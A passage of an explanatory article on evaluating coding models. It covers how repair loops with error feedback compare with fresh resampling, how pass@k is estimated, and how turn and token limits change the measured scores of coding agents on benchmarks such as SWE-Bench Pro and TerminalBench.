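In Arimbur's trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, first-attempt scores ranked the best model in the experiment below the worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of the problems on the first attempt and Llama 3.1 8B solved 10%, although Flash finished first and Llama 3.1 8B last on both other benchmarks. Arimbur attributes Flash's zero to the difficulty of the problems and the requirement that programs read input and print output in a set format. After repair, Flash reached 16% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 12%, a lead of two problems for Flash.

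It isn't always clear whether the model or the evaluator is to blame for a format error. The model made a mistake, even if a small one, if it ignored a format stated in the prompt, but the evaluator is at fault if the prompt left the format out. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (Liventsev, Grishina et al., 2023) uses the term "near miss syndrome" for the broader pattern, in which Codex often wrote programs that closely resembled the right answer but scored zero because of a detail such as the output format. For judging capability, the cause matters less than how easily the error can be fixed. If changing one line of formatting would make a program pass, its failure is poor evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

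Repair rounds don't fix every fault in the software around the model. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B still failed 18 HumanEval problems after the loop had recovered 23, for a final score of 89.0%. Arimbur attributes all 18 to errors in the provider's service or repeated failures in code extraction.

A model that fails a task because of a fault in the test set-up might have failed it anyway. In *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026), models write exact programs about mathematical objects such as permutations and graphs. GPT-5.4-mini returned no usable program for 671 of the 2,329 tasks, mostly because its hidden reasoning used up the output limit before it wrote any code. When Dan reran those tasks with a higher limit, the model produced 567 programs that ran, but only 62 were fully correct.

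The score depends heavily on how an evaluator treats the missing answers. Leaving out those 671 tasks would have given GPT-5.4-mini a score of 64.2%, but it scored 48.4% on the full set after the second run. Correcting the fault added less than three points because the model couldn't do most of the affected tasks under those conditions. Finding this out required fixing the limit and running the tasks again.

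### Tasks the model could already sometimes solve

A model may fail a task on its first attempt because it was unlucky or because the task is beyond it. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) reports that the loop mainly helps with the unlucky failures. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four benchmarks, in Python and Java. For each task, they had the model generate five separate first programs and revise the failing ones over up to ten attempts.

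A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other four first programs for the same task had passed. If that figure is a ratio of probabilities, the loop fixed at most about 3% of failures on tasks where all five first programs had failed, because 36 times a higher rate would exceed 100%.

The share of tests a failing program passed predicted recovery much less well than whether any first program had solved the task, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.71. So a program that passes nine tests out of ten on a task the model never solves may well be less likely to be recovered than one that passes two on a task the model usually solves. This fits poorly with the idea that almost-right programs are the easiest to save.

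On this evidence, the loop makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already solve some of the time, and seldom lets it solve others. Five samples give only a rough idea of which tasks a model can solve, though. Codex had a 17% chance of solving the odd-numbers task on any attempt, so all five attempts would fail 39% of the time. The model could probably solve some of the tasks it failed all five times, if only occasionally.

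Whether a run would succeed was usually clear after one repair. The first repair produced 53% of the total gain in tests passed, and by then the runs that would eventually succeed were already 46 percentage points ahead of the others. About 38% of unrecovered runs produced the same wrong program for ten attempts when the model was given only criticism of its latest version, and about 49% did when it was given its whole history of attempts. Ten repair rounds can therefore test only one idea ten times, which is much weaker evidence of inability than ten different failures.

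Showing the model the full conversation history did not improve recovery overall. On APPS-Comp, one of the harder benchmarks, it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points. Evaluators who keep the whole conversation in the prompt to resemble everyday use may be lowering the scores they measure.

### Weaker models with feedback, stronger models without

If a few rounds of feedback can add 20 points, a weaker model with feedback may outscore a stronger one without it. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,140 problems from BigCodeBench, a harder Python benchmark on which the best published single-attempt score was then 51.1%. Models had up to ten turns, with feedback ranging from compiler messages alone to full test results with written comments.

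| Model | One attempt (%) | With full test results (%) | With test results and "expert" comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 32.9 | 47.5 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 41.6 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 55.2 |

With test results and ten turns, Qwen1.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B narrowly passed the 46.0% that GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Qwen had started 13 points behind. Llama 3.1 70B, which had started almost level with GPT-4, finished well above that score. When GPT-4 received the same feedback over ten turns, it solved 70.5% of the problems and led all three models again. It also overtook GPT-4o, which had beaten it on first attempts.

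The loop barely changed CodeLlama 7B's score, so it doesn't help every model. Compiler messages alone produced almost no improvement in any model tested. GPT-4 stayed at 46.0% when given only those messages, because a compiler can't detect that a valid program gives the wrong answer.

The right-hand column needs more caution because GPT-4o wrote the "expert" comments after comparing the model's program with a correct solution. Han and colleagues checked that the comments didn't give the solution away, but they still explained where the program was wrong and how to change it. The column therefore shows how the model performs with a knowledgeable helper, not what it can do with only its own errors. This situation is realistic for a skilled user but not for a novice.

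### Harder tasks and newer models

HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, and *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that both are now too easy to separate the best models. Models may also have seen the problems during training. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, and Arimbur ran each model only once in the main experiment, so a difference of a point or two between models means little. Newer models have replaced all seven that Arimbur tested, as well as the GPT-4 generation in *ConvCodeWorld*, so the exact gains in both studies are out of date, even if the general pattern holds.

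Gains vary widely on newer and harder tasks. In *FindStatBench*, one repair round raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-235B solved completely from 37.8% to 42.7%. The model saw up to five worked examples and was told which ones its program got wrong, but it was scored on hidden examples. Results improved on 385 tasks and got worse on 274. Arimbur's totals can't show such declines, because that loop stopped once a program passed the scoring tests. The stronger gpt-oss-120b gained less than Qwen from the same procedure.

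Returns don't always diminish early, either. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model trained to write and repair specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. On 75 contest problems, a loop with only compiler messages levelled off at 44.0% because it stopped at the first specification that compiled, whether or not it was correct. When the model also received feedback from automatic judges on what the specification meant, its score reached 82.7% by the sixteenth call and was still climbing steeply over the last few calls. A limit of two or three repair rounds would have missed much of that gain.

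Feedback still helps models from late 2026, at least when it contains information they couldn't have known. In *3DCodeEdit* (2026), models edit programs that generate 3D objects, and they often fail to foresee what their code will build. GPT-6.1-sol scored 64.7% on its first attempt and 85.6% after a reviewer commented on the results. With more reasoning before a single attempt, it scored only 74.7%. The reviewer's comments contain more information than an error message, so the 21-point gain doesn't carry over to a loop that returns only error messages.

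Coding agents show even larger gains, but these have several causes. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of office software skills, GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% as an agent, 32.6 points above its single-turn result. The agent could see its errors and fix them, but it also had more tools, a different scaffold and up to an hour per task.

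## Whether the gain comes from the feedback or from extra attempts

A loop with four repair rounds gives a model five chances at each task. Unless the model returns the same program every time, its score would probably rise even if the error messages were useless. To find out what the feedback adds, an evaluator has to compare the loop with resampling that uses the same amount of compute, in which the model makes fresh attempts without seeing its errors.

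Feedback can appear to help or hurt depending on what it is compared with. Verma gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters up to eight retries on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. With real test output, the model's score rose from 56.6% to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. With fresh attempts instead, it reached 74.9%. By that comparison, seeing the failed program and the error lowered the model's score by about six points.

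### What independent attempts would achieve

Suppose a model has the same chance, `p`, of solving a task on every attempt. It fails one attempt with probability `1 - p` and fails `k` independent attempts with probability `(1 - p)^k`. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore

```
pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k
```

For the odd-numbers task, where Codex's `p` was 17%, this gives 61% for five attempts. If a loop with four repair rounds also solved the task 61% of the time, the feedback would have added nothing.

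In practice, evaluators don't know `p`. They draw `n` attempts and count the number that pass, `c`. The obvious next step is to put `c/n` into the formula in place of `p`, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives too low an answer on average. They use a different estimate:

```
pass@k = 1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose `k` attempts from the `n` that the evaluator drew. `C(n-c, k)` is the number of ways to choose `k` attempts that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of groups of `k` attempts with no success.

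Suppose three of ten attempts at a task passed, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from the ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

The simpler method gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. That would be exactly right if `p` were 30%, but a task with a higher or lower `p` could also produce three passes in ten, so the methods should be compared by their average estimates. If `p` is 30% and an evaluator repeats the ten-attempt experiment many times, the estimates from Chen and colleagues' formula average 0.832, the correct value, while those from the simpler method average about 0.76.

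### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, write it as the average of `1 - (1 - p_i)^k`, where `p_i` is the model's chance of solving task `i` on one attempt. Two benchmarks with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different values of pass@5:

| Chance of solving each task | pass@1 | pass@5 |
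|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 83% |
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a loop with five attempts scores 60% on both benchmarks. On the first, it does much worse than resampling. On the second, the feedback must have helped, because fresh attempts alone would never have solved another task.

Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving each HumanEval task, it would have solved practically all of them in 100 attempts, but it solved 70.2%. Meir and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the share of unsolved tasks falls in proportion to `k^-α`, usually with `α` between 0 and 1. If `α` is 0.5, for example, halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many attempts. The value of `α` depends on how many tasks the model has only a tiny chance of solving, and pass@1 is almost no help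 in estimating that number. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the result of fresh attempts from the single-attempt score and has to run them.

### Repair trees and equal budgets

Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repair with resampling on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). They described the loop as a repair tree. The task is the root, the model's first drafts branch from it, and one or more repairs branch from each failed draft. Before each repair, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.

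With `d` first drafts and `r` repairs per draft, the tree contains up to

```
k = d + d × r
```

programs. Olausson and colleagues compared each tree's pass rate with the same model's pass@k for that number of programs, and used the same temperature, 0.8, throughout. These are two of the results for GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS:

| First drafts | Repairs per draft | Programs in total | Pass rate relative to resampling |
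|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 times |

With similar budgets, repair was slightly better than resampling in one case and slightly worse in the other. Starting with more drafts consistently helped every model, while adding repairs to each draft gave little benefit and often lowered the pass rate at small budgets. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance that a larger set of drafts includes one that's close to correct. The plain loop from the earlier sections uses its whole budget on a single draft, which this evidence suggests is a poor use of it.

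Compared with resampling, repair did better on harder problems. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on APPS as a whole, but its pass rate on competition-level problems was up to 34% higher than with resampling. The repairs themselves succeeded less often on harder problems, with GPT-4's success rate falling from about 29% on introductory problems to about 9% on competition-level ones. But fresh attempts also succeed more often on easy problems, so a high repair success rate doesn't mean that repair is the better use of the budget.

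Counting programs slightly overstates the benefit of repair, because it leaves out the tokens used for written explanations. Olausson and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the comparison by tokens. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the procedure handled one draft at a time and stopped at the first success, as someone working with a chat assistant might.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" used human feedback to test whether the weak point was the model's explanation of its own errors. Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, wrote explanations for 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two per program. GPT-4 then produced 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the human ones.

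The number of attempts was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the content of the explanations, not from extra attempts. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants, and GPT-4 never expressed any uncertainty. However, the participants could read GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, and nobody recorded how long they took. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of better feedback but not the effort of producing it.

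### Repair and resampling on newer models

Arimbur repeated the comparison on HumanEval with four newer models, and repair came out better than it had in 2023:

| Model | Repair, up to five attempts (%) | Tokens | Resampling, five attempts (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 195,000 | 79.9 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 112,000 | 90.9 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 155,000 | 86.0 | 255,000 |
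| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 102,000 | 92.7 | 223,000 |

Resampling did better for the weakest model, while repair matched or beat it for the other three. Arimbur concludes that error messages become more useful as models get better at interpreting them. The differences are small, though. Out of 164 problems, repair solved four more than resampling with Llama 3.3 70B and five fewer with Llama 3.1 8B.

The two methods differed in temperature as well as feedback. Repair ran at temperature zero and resampling at 0.8, because at zero the fresh attempts would have been nearly identical. It's hard to tell which method this favoured. Chen and colleagues found that one small Codex model did best at 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with 100, so 0.8 may be too high for five attempts. But temperature zero can make a repair loop repeat the same wrong answer. Arimbur acknowledges the problem and suggests running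 repair at a higher temperature as well.

The token counts are less informative than they look, because the repair loop stopped at the first success, while resampling drew five programs for every problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved 136 of the 164 problems on its first attempt, so its repair loop produced only 236 programs, compared with 820 for resampling.

If resampling had also stopped at the first success, and the model had still solved 136 problems on the first attempt, the other 28 would have needed at most four more attempts each, for a total of at most 276 programs. At the average length of the resampled programs and their prompts, that is about 78,000 tokens, compared with the 112,000 that repair used. The same calculation favours resampling for the other three models. Repair's apparent saving in tokens therefore probably comes from the stopping rule, and the case for repair rests on the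 small differences in pass rate.

Meir and colleagues' work suggests a fairer baseline. They share one budget across the whole benchmark and count how many different tasks the model solves. Their method attempts each task once, drops the solved tasks and repeats the process on the rest. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more tasks on average, because a task the model has already failed several times is probably hard. Working on each task until it's solved, by contrast, can use up the entire budget on one impossible task.

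### Replacing the feedback with a placebo

Even at equal cost, a comparison between repair and resampling changes two things at once. The repair prompt contains the failed program as well as the error message, and each could have its own effect. Verma separated them by adding a placebo, a prompt that contained the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong. All retries ran at temperature 0.8. The table gives the share of MBPP+ tasks that three Qwen models solved within eight retries:

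| Model size | First attempt (%) | Fresh attempts (%) | Failed program and bare notice (%) | Failed program and test output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 |

The smaller models did worse when they saw their failed programs, and the test output didn't measurably help at any size. When asked to diagnose the failure in words first, the largest model reached 82.8%, which was statistically tied with fresh attempts but took two and a half times as many output tokens.

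The harm from seeing the failed program shrank as the models' first-attempt scores rose, and Verma found the same pattern in models from the DeepSeek-Coder family. Verma attributes this to all the models staying close to their failed programs, since a stronger model's failed program is a better place to start. Stronger models are unlikely to be making better use of the error messages, because the messages added nothing measurable even for the 7-billion-parameter model. Verma's explanation could also apply to Arimbur's results, where repair also worked better with stronger models.

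Chen and colleagues found a related effect in 2021. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. In their experiment, however, this gap grew with model size. The difference may be because Verma's models were told that the program had failed, while Codex was not told that the code in its prompt had bugs.

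İşcan ran a similar test on tasks that looked beyond the models' reach. It covered 290 combinations of a task and a small model, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each method then got four more attempts:

| What the model saw | Combinations solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic text laid out like feedback | 11 |
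| Its failed program and facts from the test run | 26 |

The facts in the feedback helped, since generic text in the same layout helped much less. But they only offset the harm of showing the model its failed program, so it would have done just as well starting afresh. Four more attempts without feedback solved 9% of the combinations that had failed eight times.

Neither Verma nor İşcan tested a model above 7 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the much stronger models that evaluators now test, though evaluators can still use the same method. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports a gain over several turns also run repeated attempts without feedback and attempts where the model gets only its own comments. AISI has also compared runs with and without feedback.

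### When to repair and when to start again

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat the choice between repairing a program and starting again as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each program is a machine, and repairing it is a pull of the lever. Their method, REx, keeps an estimate of the chance that the next repair of each program will succeed:

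```
θ ~ Beta(1 + C×h, 1 + C×(1 - h) + N)
```

Here `θ` is that chance, `h` is the share of tests the program passes, `N` is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and `C` sets how much weight the test results get. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and the average of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Programs that pass more tests get a higher estimate, and each failed repair lowers the estimate.

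With `C` at 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with an average estimate of 0.75. After six failed repairs, the average drops to 0.5, the same as for a program that passes half its tests and hasn't been repaired yet. REx treats a fresh start as the repair of an empty program, whose estimate also starts at 0.5 and falls with each failed attempt. At each step, REx draws a random value from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, so it still occasionally repairs programs with low estimates.

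On three kinds of problem, including APPS, REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer calls to the model than other strategies, though it didn't reduce the number of calls on the introductory APPS problems. It usually solved only slightly more problems in the end. A better search strategy mainly reduces the number of calls needed to reach a solution, which matters a great deal when the evaluator tightly limits attempts.

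The share of tests passed is only a rough guide to which programs a model can repair. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose between proposed repairs using the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a description of each repair. On programs known to be fixable, their system, CodeTriage, needed an average of 11.5 revisions to find a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best earlier method and 16.5 for random choice. Without the test output and diagnosis, it needed 16% more revisions. So the error text contained useful information about which repair to try, even though Verma's small models got no measurable benefit from reading it.

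With eleven other models doing the repairs and a limit of 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%. The gap between good search strategies is now small, at least on these problems.

Models are worse at making this choice without running the code. In *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025), a model reviewed its own program and decided whether to refine it or try a new approach. For many of the problems, at least one of eight fresh attempts was correct, but self-review failed to take advantage of this even when the model could write up to 17 programs.

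### What each kind of gain says about capability

Fresh attempts raise a score by finding programs that the model could already write, if only occasionally, but someone still has to recognise the right one. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems on one attempt and 77.5% when the unit tests could pick out a correct program from 100 attempts. Selecting the program in which the model had the highest average confidence raised the score to only 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depends on being able to check the results.

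If a loop beats resampling with the same amount of compute and under the same conditions, the feedback has helped the model reach programs it would otherwise seldom write. For example, in the MBPP problem about the most common words, one failed test can reveal that the answer must contain exactly four words. If the model then passes, that is good evidence that it can write the program and can work out a missing requirement from an error, provided a test exposes that requirement.

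Chen and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if prompting, a little further training or some other technique can bring out a latent ability without adding a new one. Resampling easily meets this condition. An error message from running the program arguably does too, since anyone who can run the program will get the same message. GPT-4's 52.6% repair rate with human-written explanations is different, because the people who wrote them supplied part of the solution.

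An evaluator can also check whether feedback made the difference on a particular task. If 100 fresh attempts all fail, the model's chance on a single attempt is probably below 3%, so five fresh attempts would succeed at most about 14% of the time. If the loop solves the task within five attempts in eight runs out of ten, it is doing better than resampling could. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggests that such tasks are uncommon, because the loop seldom repaired a failed program unless another first attempt at the same task had passed. One successful run isn't enough to identify such a task, especially if the evaluator picked the task out of hundreds because the loop happened to solve it.

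## How attempt limits and token budgets change the scores of coding agents

A coding agent can test and repair its program dozens of times in one run, so how much it repairs depends on when the run ends. A run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches the evaluator's limit on tokens, time, money or turns (a turn is one message from the model, usually with a command to run). A run that reaches a limit before the agent submits normally scores zero, the same as a wrong program.

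McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the limits in published tests vary widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, evaluators have limited agents to anywhere from 50 to 250 turns. TerminalBench, whose tasks involve typing commands into a terminal, has a separate time limit for each task, ranging from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours with a median of 15 minutes.

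An agent also uses up a token budget quickly, because it processes its whole context again on every turn. Once the context holds 100,000 tokens, each new command uses about that many more, so 10 million tokens cover only about a hundred more turns.

### When "failed" means "stopped"

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on one task, with a limit of 10 million tokens per run:

| Run | Outcome |
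|---|---|
| 1 | Correct after 400,000 tokens |
| 2 | Correct after 1.2 million tokens |
| 3 | Correct after 6 million tokens |
| 4 | Gave up after 3 million tokens |
| 5 | Still working at 10 million tokens |

The success rate is three in five. With a limit of 1 million tokens, it would have been one in five, and two of the four failures would have been runs stopped before they reached a correct answer. Run 5 is still ambiguous at 10 million tokens because nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

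A cumulative success curve shows the success rate at every budget up to the limit. Its height at `t` tokens is

```
S(t) = (runs with a correct answer by t tokens) / (all runs)
```

For the five runs above, the curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator can therefore run each task once with a generous limit and read the scores for all smaller limits from the curve. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not hold if it has information about the limit and shortens its work to fit.

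If an agent's success rate is still rising at the largest token budget tested, a larger budget would probably produce more successes. A plateau may mean that the agent has reached the limit of its ability, or that a different rule, such as a cap on turns, stopped the runs before they could use the tokens.

Token limits mostly cut off the longest tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports how AISI compared agents' token use with the time a human expert would need on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take an expert a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long tasks. A single token limit across a benchmark may therefore leave an agent almost no chance on the long tasks, even if it is ample for the short ones.

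### A test with much larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, drew success curves for seven benchmarks with limits far above the usual ones:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Works in a computer terminal | 86 | 10 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves hard mathematics problems and submits code | 12 | 10 million |
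| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Responds to medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Capture-the-flag | Breaks into a system to find a secret string | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The results for the first five benchmarks cover six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The results for the two cybersecurity benchmarks come from earlier AISI tests, one with ten models and one with five, run in nearly the same way.

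All six models used the same simple scaffold. When the context grew past 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier turns, so a run could exceed the amount of text the model can read at once. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each submission, the model received a prompt to consider whether its approach was right, then refine its answer or try something substantially different.

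Each model had ten runs on each task. In five runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. (On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the model saw its points instead.) In the other five, the software replied only that it had saved the answer. A separate model stopped any run with at least three equivalent submissions in a row, so that a stuck agent didn't use up its whole budget repeating itself.

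### What further submissions add

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table gives the gain from the first submission to the end of the run, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With correctness feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
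| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the gain came without any feedback on the submissions. The agents could already run code and see errors before they submitted, and asking them to think again corrected many wrong submissions. A test that allows one submission therefore misses solutions the agent could have found if it had kept working.

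Correctness feedback made a statistically significant difference to final success on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, but not on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, the gain from first to final submission was 4.0 points larger with feedback than without, compared with 3.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but the TerminalBench gap came from different starting scores. McFadyen and colleagues' figures imply that TerminalBench runs started at about 53% with feedback and 57% without, and finished at about 66% in both conditions. The model makes its first submission before it receives any feedback, so the difference in starting scores must be due to chance. On SWE-Bench Pro, runs started at about 53% in both conditions and finished at about 69% with feedback and 66% without.

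The gains without feedback should be interpreted with some caution, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the team counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced good answers with worse ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

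Most of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro came in the first few submissions, as it did for the short Python problems in the earlier experiments. Three submissions with feedback, or four without, produced 90% of the total gain. On TerminalBench, the same share took five submissions with feedback and 14 without. A limit of three or four submissions would therefore have little effect on SWE-Bench Pro scores but would lower TerminalBench scores considerably.

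### What larger budgets add

To see whether the usual token budgets are large enough, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at those budgets with scores at their own limits. For the two coding benchmarks, whose usual limits are in turns or minutes, they estimated how many tokens an agent would have used by then. They took the top of the range as the starting point:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
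|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The fourth column shows only small gains from more tokens on both coding benchmarks, but it doesn't account for how much each budget grew. FrontierMath's budget grew tenfold, while TerminalBench's grew by only 37%. To adjust for this, the last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. For TerminalBench, that is 1.26 / log(10 / 7.3), or about 9 points per tenfold increase.

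This figure is rough because it is extrapolated from a small gain over a short stretch of the curve. But it fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off.

Among the runs with feedback that never found a correct answer, about 39% on TerminalBench ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% did, and nearly all the others ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. More tokens would have done little for those agents unless something had prompted them to try a new idea.

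The comparison also starts from the highest published limits. On TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, while at least half the tasks allow no more than 15 minutes. The Decoder reports that success on the two coding benchmarks rose by about 25% as the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Anyone who tests a coding agent with a budget near the low end of the usual range could therefore miss a substantial part of what it can do.

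The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain. The subset had only twelve problems, so each was worth more than eight percentage points, and the gain varied greatly between models. Some of the problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one run or on ten separate runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting their recorded runs short at the smaller limit. The right-hand column gives pass@10 for the short runs:

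| Benchmark | Total limit | One long run (%) | Ten short runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50.1 | 78.4 |

Ten short runs did better than one long run with the same total token budget on every benchmark, but on the coding benchmarks the advantage was small and appeared only with large budgets. On TerminalBench, ten runs overtook one when the total was between 5 and 10 million tokens, and on SWE-Bench Pro between 23 and 30 million. With smaller budgets, each short run probably ended before the agent had read the relevant files and tried a fix. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to answer a question, ten runs were already better at about 219,000 tokens in total.

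This small advantage may still overstate the benefit of short runs, because the two methods had the same token limit but may not have used the same number of tokens. A long run on SWE-Bench Pro usually ended when the agent began to repeat itself, with part of its 30 million tokens unused. Ten runs that each got stuck in the same way would have used more in total. Arimbur's comparison of repair with resampling had a similar weakness, because only one method stopped early.

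The gain from extra attempts is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer, which is much harder for medical advice than for a program with reliable tests.

### Newer models make better use of large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts: which tasks a model can solve, how often it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. They counted a task as one the model can solve if at least two runs solved it, which excludes a single lucky success.

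Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks the team analysed. The comparison leaves out The Last Ones because it has only one task. Newer models also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. Token use fell less consistently, though it did fall on both coding benchmarks.

Newer models' extra reach and reliability show up most clearly at large token budgets, so a small budget can hide progress. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder, a frontier model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Measured progress was also faster at the larger budget, where frontier models' time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller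 one. Newer models still scored worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

Splitting the budget into separate runs helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, as did GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath. Repeated submission within a run also tended to help newer models less on TerminalBench, probably because they solved more tasks on the first submission, but there was essentially no such trend on SWE-Bench Pro. These patterns are tentative because they come from only six models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones.

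### Cybersecurity tasks and the cost of a success

The strongest evidence that usual limits are too low comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes parallel tests that AISI and the AI security company Irregular each ran on its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Before November 2025, larger budgets seldom changed results much, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released that month made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

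In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate:

```
success rate ≈ a + b × log2(budget)
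```

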